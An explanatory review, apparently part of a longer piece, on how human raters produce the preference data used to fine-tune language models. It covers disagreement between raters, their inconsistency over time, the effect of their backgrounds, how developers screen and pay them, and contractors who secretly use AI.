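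Two or more answers won majority acceptance on 85 of the prompts (79%). One prompt concerned showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If those two had been forced to choose, they might have picked different answers, which would have been recorded as disagreement. Chua and colleagues instead stress that a forced choice makes opinion look more settled than it is, because it always produces a winner.

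The 79% figure is less informative than it looks, because the participants accepted most of what they saw: 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. Suppose each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate. The probability that at least two of three participants accept a given answer would be

0.65² × (3 − 2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.72

and putting 0.72 into the same formula gives the probability that at least two of the three answers win a majority, which is about 0.8. The result therefore shows how readily people accepted answers, but it is not evidence that they agreed about which ones to accept.

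Individual participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of 321 cases (70%), a better finding for the study's purpose because it does not depend on agreement between participants. But Chua and colleagues told participants that there was no single correct answer, which probably encouraged them to accept more answers, and chose topics on which Malaysians might be expected to differ. They do not present the figures as estimates for Malaysia as a whole, and they did not run a forced-choice version for comparison. People can find two answers acceptable and still prefer one, so some of the disagreement in a forced choice would reflect real, if mild, preferences.

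### How much does a rater's background explain?

If raters disagree because their values differ, they might disagree along lines of race, gender, age or nationality. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research and two British universities, presents two sets of ratings collected to study this. For the first, the researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for balance across ethnic and age groups. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other risks, and a single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The second set covers 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the United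 States.

In the smaller set, about 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority of raters disagreed with Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The same experts define the guidelines for raters, so they may have interpreted "unsafe" more strictly rather than held different values.

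*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that Black and White raters judged differently. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the Black raters, 70% judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The groups were small (23 and 25 people), but the difference is large, and the history of lynching is an obvious explanation.

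Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset of more than 100,000 judgements and found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone, but combinations of the two did matter. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe. Age also had an effect on its own. Demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variation in ratings. Demographics alone must explain less than that, because the phase made the largest difference and different phases used different conversations.

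Other studies differ on how much background matters. According to *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), women's safety ratings closely resembled one another and differed significantly from men's. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a set of tweets on which overall agreement was low (kappa = 0.25), although members of many demographic groups agreed well with one another and differed from the majority. That analysis was preliminary, and comparing enough groups will turn up a few that stand out by chance.

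Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count ratings. In POPQUORN, a dataset of comments rated for offensiveness, 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings, or roughly 50 each. If several of the older raters happen to be strict, an analysis that treats all their ratings as independent will exaggerate the effect of age. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) avoided this by giving each rater a separate baseline. It found no clear effect of any rater characteristic by itself, in POPQUORN or in a second dataset on hate speech, although an earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found effects of age and gender. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the comments. Background mattered in combination with wording, since hateful words affected older people's ratings more strongly.

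Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how well demographic details predict an individual's ratings. They trained a language model to predict the ratings with and without those details. The details helped a great deal with American opinion polls, where political affiliation predicts many answers well, but added little on the other datasets, including DICES.

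*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of tweets rated for sexism, attributes 92% of the variation in labels to differences between the tweets and the remaining 8% to demographics and unexplained error. The 92% implies more agreement about which tweets are sexist than there probably is, since the majority labels of men and women matched on only 74% of the tweets.

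These studies suggest that a rater's background can matter a great deal for a particular conversation but still be a poor guide to how that person will rate the next one. Two raters of the same age, gender and ethnicity will often disagree.

### Noise or information?

The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement as noise. Developers who take the same view usually use the majority label, have raters discuss an item until they agree, or set aside the most problematic items (Kraus and Kroll, 2025, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*).

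In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty described a theory called CrowdTruth, in which a rating depends jointly on the rater, the item and the question. A disagreement may therefore come from an ambiguous item or a poor question as well as from a careless rater. Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluations should take disagreement into account, because it can reflect ambiguity and differences in people's values.

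The best reply from those who want to reduce noise is that some ratings are bad. A rater who thinks 2100 is a leap year, for example, is making a factual error rather than contributing a perspective. DICES was meant to preserve diversity of opinion, yet its creators still removed 19 of 123 raters, some for giving every conversation the same label. Kraus and Kroll object similarly to Basile's earlier position that no rater's response to a subjective task is more valid than another's.

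Defenders of disagreement can reply that attempts to remove noise also remove opinions. Homan and colleagues flagged raters as possibly unreliable if, among other things, they disagreed with the others unusually often. They checked each case by hand before excluding anyone, but this criterion could flag a thoughtful dissenter as well as a careless rater. Pursuing agreement can also spoil the measurement. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA who classified violence on television concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

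Kraus and Kroll propose deciding task by task whether disagreement between raters is an error. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Identifying sexist language draws on people's beliefs and experience, so developers should record the disagreement. Classifying images falls in between, because some pictures are ambiguous. This is sensible advice for tasks that involve one kind of question. But choosing the better of two answers can involve a checkable fact, a preference for brevity and a moral conviction at once, so the developer would have to classify each disagreement rather than the task as a whole.

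*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers they were comparing. Re-reading was associated with agreement, while longer and more circular reading paths were associated with disagreement. The study proposes flagging unusually fast reading as a sign of poor work and repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence. Neither sign is conclusive, since a rater may re-read two answers because the choice is hard.

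Sorensen and colleagues found, on all four of their large datasets, that a rater's past ratings helped predict how that rater would differ from others in future. This would not happen if disagreement were only random error. They also had a language model write a short summary of each rater's apparent values, which kept more than 70% of the information useful for prediction. On DICES, sorting raters into two groups by such summaries kept 60% of it. Much of the disagreement about safety therefore follows a pattern, even though demographics do not reveal it. The pattern may not reflect values, however, because a rater who calls almost everything unsafe is easy to predict whether they do so from moral conviction or because they misunderstood the instructions.

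## Does the same rater judge the same way twice?

A rater who judges the same item differently on different days cannot reliably agree with anyone else. This inconsistency also makes the rater's judgements less accurate against a given standard, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020).

### A ceiling on agreement

Let p be the probability that a rater chooses answer A in a comparison, and let a = 2p − 1 be the rater's lean, which runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). A rater who sees the comparison twice makes the same choice both times with probability

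p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + a²) / 2

If a second rater has lean b, the two raters agree with probability (1 + ab) / 2. Because ab is never larger than the average of a² and b², the agreement rate of two raters who judge independently cannot exceed the average of their self-consistency rates. If each repeats 75% of their own choices, they will agree on at most 75% of comparisons, even if they lean the same way on every one.

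A self-consistency rate of 75% may be realistic. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) asked people to label the same texts again in four language tasks and found that they gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of their judgements. If they were equally inconsistent, almost all of their disagreement could have come from individual raters changing their own answers. If they would have repeated 95% of their choices, most of it must have come from differences between raters. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which was the case, and Abercrombie and colleagues found in a systematic review that researchers in the field rarely report self-consistency.

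### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers found this problem long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them seemed to have no opinion on those issues. An answer given without an underlying opinion is called a non-attitude. For example, someone who has never thought about who should own the electricity network may favour public ownership in spring and private ownership in autumn, without having changed their mind. People answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

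The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, the constructed preference. People weigh real considerations, but they form their judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments Slovic published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but bid more for the one they had turned down. Wording can also change choices, as when people respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same.

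Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that both problems affect fine-tuning on human feedback. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values. A constructed preference carries some, but may change with the wording. They do not claim that every rating has these problems. Choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than taking a position on an abstract political question, and raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more problems with ratings that involve harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value.

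### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had scored similar items differently. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and paired prompts with similar embeddings. They counted a pair as conflicting if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

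By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) conflicted. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so the conflicts were not caused by a few unreliable raters.

The PRISM rate is hard to interpret. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but reports 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them in conflict, and the paper does not explain the difference. A more basic problem is that similar prompts can receive different answers, and a rater who gives one answer 80 and a different answer to the same question 50 has not contradicted herself. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical answers.

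In 44 of the conflicts, the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were the same. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
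| Measurement artefact (the rater misread or misunderstood the task) | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases show that raters sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores conflicted, and don't report how many exact repeats received matching scores. The count of 44 pairs also slightly overstates the evidence, because three of them probably come from the three scores for the greeting. The situation can also differ even when the prompt and answer match. One rater gave 100 and then 50 to a polite reply to a thank-you message, but may have been scoring the advice that came before it.

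The researchers acknowledge that the categories are their own interpretation. They report that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes. This largely follows from their definition, because they had decided that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about such exchanges, and this was one of their grounds for calling a rating a non-attitude.

### The same request in different words

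Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so its evidence is about whether raters score a request the same way when the wording changes. The 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of prompts, three of which one researcher judged to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it.

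In the other four pairs, the researcher expected raters to score one prompt as more harmful than the other. One such pair compared a story about children abusing a cat for days, with its injuries described, with a supposedly milder one about children tormenting a cat. Raters scored the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%).

The headline rate of 35.7% covers all seven pairs, including those on which a careful rater should give different scores. In 106 of the 240 conflicts counted in the appendix, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected. Without these, the rate falls to about 20%.

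Even the pairs meant to be equivalent may differ in meaning. Raters scored one version of the reactor request 15 points higher on average than the other. The higher-scoring version mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other was about how to maximise power output, which some raters may have taken for an engineering goal. In a follow-up survey with reworded items, two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more, but the survey had only 15 participants.

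### Removing the least consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the verdict of a whole group. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had a ratio below 1, so their scores followed some pattern. Age, politics, education and other personal details predicted almost none of the differences between raters, which means a developer could not use these details to screen for consistency.

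The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Dropping the less consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters also scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than those dropped, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the group's verdict more lenient.

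But the ratio is a poor measure of self-consistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. One rater scores them all 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first rater's scores don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is zero, provided her scores vary elsewhere. The second rater's ratio may be high even if he would give the same scores a month later. The first rater is also stricter, with an average of 90 against 50, so strict raters can seem more consistent just because they draw fewer distinctions.

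Some verdicts would change whichever raters were dropped. The researchers report in an appendix that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent half of the raters and on 11 when they kept only the less consistent half, but they give no figure for a random half. They also did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

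### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for the conflicts is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts persist among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that the conflicts vary with a prompt's wording and content. This is a reasonable argument that inattention doesn't explain every conflict, but the paper gives no separate conflict rate for the attentive raters. Inattention also remains the most natural explanation for some of its examples, such as a greeting scored 10, which could easily be a careless click.

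Another objection is that developers could account for the inconsistency with a better statistical model, by extending the Bradley–Terry formula to give each rater an error rate and each item a level of difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models might fit the data. They also accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. But they reply that a model with extra noise parameters does not distinguish non-attitudes, which a developer should discard, from constructed preferences, which a developer should address by asking a better question. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly. This second argument is weaker because it depends on the inconsistency ratio.

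### Asking again on purpose

The best evidence comes from studies designed to ask people the same question more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten.

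In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants after exclusions, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when almost everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Only five participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

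Many of the changes were probably between options that people found almost equally good, since they wavered most when the patients came out nearly equal on the criteria they seemed to be using. Carelessness does not explain the changes well. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over choices that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. They could also correct a choice before confirming it, but did so less than 2% of the time.

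Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. For the same person on different days, the predictions matched on about 80% of possible pairs of patients. For different people, with each model fitted to all of one person's sessions, they matched on about 73%. The figure for a simulated participant who followed fixed rules was only 89%, so the fitting causes part of the mismatch. Even so, one person's judgments varied between days nearly as much as judgments varied between people.

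Choosing between patients is a weightier task than judging a chatbot's answers, but the format is the same as in human-feedback fine-tuning. The contrast between easy and divisive pairs probably carries over to chatbot ratings. If so, raters are least consistent with themselves on the items where they also disagree most with one another, and some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being undecided.

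*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, reports that its raters' scores were highly stable. People compared pairs of model answers for form, meaning and overall similarity, and judged some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. Their scores on a five-point scale moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. But the average would be the same if between a fifth and a third of the scores moved by one point and the rest stayed the same, a share not far from the 25% that Abercrombie and colleagues found. The raters also agreed much less with one another than with themselves, with a correlation of only 0.467 for overall similarity, so raters can be stable without sharing a standard.

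A rater can also be more consistent in one part of a judgement than in another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels shifted in a regular way, with much the same sequence starting one step earlier or later. One reader of three myths is weak evidence about raters in general, but the case shows how someone can apply a stable scheme and still fail a test of self-consistency.

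A rater may judge the same text differently the second time because they have learned the task and corrected early mistakes. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of how people learn to recognise social influence in texts, compared each rater's labels for the same texts before and after the main annotation work.

Developers could measure self-consistency fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeating items would not identify a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from everyone else.

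### Order and fatigue

Psychologists know that the order in which people see information can change their judgement, so a rater might favour whichever answer appears first. The studies above provide little evidence of how large this effect is. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order at every repetition, so their results can't separate any effect of order from the effect of time. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* changed their judgements little when the order was reversed, but they were judging how similar two answers were, which doesn't depend on which comes first. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to show some raters the same comparison in both orders and others the same comparison twice in one order, with the same delay between viewings.

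The evidence on fatigue is more indirect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined tweets that several people had labelled. Kappa was 0.98 when they all labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Delays were longest in the later batches, which the study attributes to academic pressure on the raters.

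Tired or distracted raters could explain this pattern, but so could harder tweets in the later batches. A kappa of 0.98 is so high that people labelling at the same time may have been conferring. The study compares different raters, so it cannot show that any individual became less consistent. Labelling speed had no visible relation to agreement.

### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that raters who spend long periods reading about abuse, suicide or violence may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction. Collecting more ratings would not average out this shift, though it would average out errors from fatigue if those are random. The paper proposes a way to test the hypothesis but does not measure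 the shift.

Its argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose unaffected raters would split evenly between a comforting answer and a more reserved one. If strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the comforting answer's chance of being chosen in each by 15 percentage points, its overall share rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 50% to 53%. More judgements under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. A reward model that fits this share scores the comforting answer higher by ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, the fully trained model's odds of giving the comforting answer are multiplied by e^(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3.

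The percentages are illustrative. Most of the evidence that such work causes lasting psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read disturbing material all day. Some of those workers may also compare model answers, and some comparisons involve distressing prompts, but public sources do not show how common either is.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' preferences drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If preferences stay stable after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure, but only developers and their contractors hold the records needed for it.

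Outsiders can examine only the finished models, where a comforting style could equally be the developer's deliberate choice. The proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of a Tülu 3 model on 200 prompts to test whether the paper's measures of emotional style work. It could not detect the effect of strain on human raters, because GPT-4o, another language model, rated the newly generated comparisons used in the Tülu model's preference training.

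## Who are the raters, and how are they chosen?

Developers find most of their raters through freelance marketplaces and staffing companies, then keep the people whose work they like, so these raters are not a representative sample of the public or of the people who use the model.

### OpenAI's screening in 2022

InstructGPT is still the best-documented case, although OpenAI's rating projects have since become far larger. OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for it through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data.

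Candidates took four tests. They marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. They ranked several answers to the same prompt. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from one to seven. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that covered a broad range of them but could not legally hire by demographic group.

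The researchers scored candidates on the first two tests by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. They looked for at least 75% agreement on each, and six out of seven for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was a matter of judgement.

A cutoff of 75% is demanding, because the researchers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A candidate who matched the researchers at that rate would have only about a 37% chance of scoring at least 75 on a test of 100 comparisons, so a strict cutoff would have selected raters partly by luck.

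### How hiring can produce a consensus

Choosing raters by how often they agree with the developer's researchers can create a consensus that the candidates did not have. Suppose a developer gives candidates 100 comparisons. In 30 of them, a user makes a crude request, and one answer plays along while the other declines. Half the candidates always prefer the playful answer and half always prefer the refusal. On the other 70 comparisons, every candidate agrees with the researchers 90% of the time, which gives each about 63 matches.

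The researchers prefer refusals. Candidates who agree earn the remaining 30 points and finish with about 93. Those who prefer the playful answers stay at 63, so a cutoff of 75 excludes them.

Two candidates picked at random before the test would have disagreed about crude requests half the time, but two raters who passed it never do, although nobody has changed their mind. If the researchers had preferred the playful answers, the same test would have selected raters who all favoured those instead.

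InstructGPT's figures show little sign of this effect, since the unscreened raters agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones. But overall agreement is a weak test of the effect on sensitive material, because raters marked only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive. Even if screening had raised agreement on those prompts from 50% to 100%, the overall rate would have risen by only about 3.5 percentage points.

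The agreement figures are stronger evidence for ordinary prompts, which the ranking test covered. If that test had admitted only people with one kind of taste, we would expect the screened raters to agree with each other more than the others did, and they didn't. Perhaps most candidates already ranked ordinary answers similarly. But two groups can have the same agreement rate while preferring different answers, so screening may still have changed which answers raters preferred.

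### Who InstructGPT's raters were

Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35, and seventeen had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but this doesn't quite match their table of nationalities, in which 22% were Filipino, 17% were American, and 22% were from Bangladesh, which is in South Asia. The survey's ethnicity question had no South Asian option, so some Bangladeshi raters probably chose "Southeast Asian".

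More than half of the pool did not answer. If there were exactly 40 raters, the share under 35 could have been anywhere from 35% to 88%.

About 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, so these raters were usually judging answers on someone else's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater reading only the prompt may have misjudged what the customer wanted.

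### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's raters each held a conversation with a model, writing their own requests and choosing between two replies at every turn. The company recruited most of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where it invited US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. It had also tried the site's general and international workers but thought their data considerably worse, based only on spot checks.

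The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge its replies well, so they read samples of the conversations but did not check the raters' choices between replies. They vetted a second group, hired through Upwork, about as lightly.

The researchers found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in the project's datasets, each of the 20 made about 6,500 on average. However many others took part, two comparisons drawn at random would then come from the same person at least 3.2% of the time (20 × 0.04²), about as often as if 31 people had split the work equally. If one of the 20 tended to prefer long replies, that preference could have affected thousands of comparisons.

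Anthropic later sent its most important tasks to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half of them from Upwork, and talked with them daily. The other workers mainly did red-teaming, in which they provoked the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The people who judged helpfulness were therefore partly different from those who judged harmfulness.

The two companies' surveys show how much the pools differed.

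| | InstructGPT's raters | Anthropic's select raters | Anthropic's other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Both companies were training a general assistant in English at about the same time. One relied largely on young graduates, many of them from the Philippines and Bangladesh, and the other mostly on White raters in the United States. Neither pool had many older people. (The next section considers whether such differences change the resulting model.)

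### The workforce of 2025 and 2026

Specialist vendors now do much of the hiring. Surge AI, founded in 2020, has worked for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It had about 110 employees in 2025, but Reuters reported that year that it had contracted with more than a million people to label data. Its early projects were in search, recommendations and content moderation, but it now emphasises specialised fields such as medicine, law and academic research.

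Mercor, another vendor, calls its contractors experts and says that clients need their expertise and judgement. This is the company's description of its own product, and a credential does not guarantee that the work uses the expertise behind it. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes a journalist who labels AI-generated videos and prompts for quality and feels he uses no journalism skills. Another graduate, Khaleda Khan, looked for entry-level media work for four to five months before she became a trainer for xAI's chatbot, Grok.

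*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, gives the most detailed account of current rating work, based on leaked documents. It reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too. According to International Business Times Australia's summary of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor first writes down what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of the reply and scores each from one to seven.

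OpenAI tells these raters to mark replies down for flattery, emojis, a patronising tone and claims to human experience. According to another summary, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the raters do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. One rater described the work as very rote. It reportedly pays more than $50 an hour.

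Project Lily's raters therefore have a quite different task from Anthropic's in 2022, when Anthropic largely let people decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. If two Project Lily raters both penalise an emoji, they may have done so because they read the same guidelines. Their agreement is evidence that the guidelines are clear, but little evidence of whether either rater dislikes emojis.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports from an internal document that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. A pool of that size could have a much wider range of opinions than InstructGPT's 40 raters did. But as Anthropic's data show, the size of a pool is a poor guide to how many people's judgements dominate the dataset.

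### Raters who use AI

OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work, but some do. Cox spoke to three contractors, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI showed him what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The evidence is a few anonymous accounts and some internal documents, which show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

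Contractors who review other contractors' work are expected to catch raters who use AI. They may not use AI detection tools, which their instructions call unreliable, and must instead judge the overall pattern of a rater's work. Typical signs include repeated words, heavy use of the em dash and very fast completion. Most of these appear only in written comments, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and writes the comment unaided would be hard to catch. An honest rater who often uses dashes might be suspected and would have trouble responding, because reviewers must not tell raters why they suspect AI.

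Measuring agreement would not reliably expose the problem either. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts agreed with one another on 70.8% of judgements and with an automated grader on 65.7%. Suppose a share s of a pool secretly passes its work to one such grader, which always gives the same verdict. The pool's agreement rate becomes

(1 − s)² × 0.708 + 2s(1 − s) × 0.657 + s²

If a fifth of the raters do this, the rate is 70.3%, almost the same as in an honest pool. If half of them do, it rises to 75.6%, and the pool looks more consistent than the experts. In both cases, the model being trained learns partly from another model's preferences, although the developer paid for human ones.

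A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that he or she either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports the contractor. If honest raters prefer answer A to answer B three to one, the reward gap is 1.10. If 10% of judgements are random, A's share falls from 75% to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97. If 10% of raters instead choose the answer they think is worse, A's share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. Scattered sabotage weakens the signal without reversing it, but a habit that raters share, such as consulting the same chatbot, can shift it in one direction.

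### Review, pay and instructions

Quality control can also influence raters' judgement after they are hired. Anthropic's 2022 paper describes the usual method, in which researchers prepare "golden" labels for a set of items and mix those items into everyone's work. Raters then have an incentive to match the golden labels, and newcomers have an incentive to match experienced colleagues.

Checking raters' choices against reviewers' can catch carelessness, but it also rewards raters for guessing what the reviewers think. A rater who prefers answer B, but expects seven reviewers in ten to prefer A, is more likely to pass review by choosing A. If many raters reason this way, the agreement rate rises without any change in what they believe.

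Anthropic tried having its raters review one another's conversations but found the resulting agreement scores misleading. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so raters who often raised difficult topics tended to score lower. Dismissing the lowest scorers would have removed some of the most ambitious raters. Anthropic did not use the scores to select people, although it banned a few for very poor work. Other projects, such as AlpacaFarm, have selected raters by agreement.

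How raters are paid affects how long they spend on a judgement. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, and Upwork can pay by the hour. Anthropic noticed that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. Among its select raters, Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons, although the Upwork group was of similar size. Anthropic raised the rate for slower tasks, which would have reduced the pressure to hurry, but the fastest workers still had the most influence on the dataset.

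Instructions can change partway through a project. While InstructGPT's raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater following the instructions could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation. All 19 raters who answered a satisfaction survey still agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The Project Lily rater, however, complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware.

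In December 2024, Google reportedly told raters to judge material they did not fully understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, describes the change for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that evaluated answers from Google's Gemini model. Raters had previously been instructed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, say, coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked the expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

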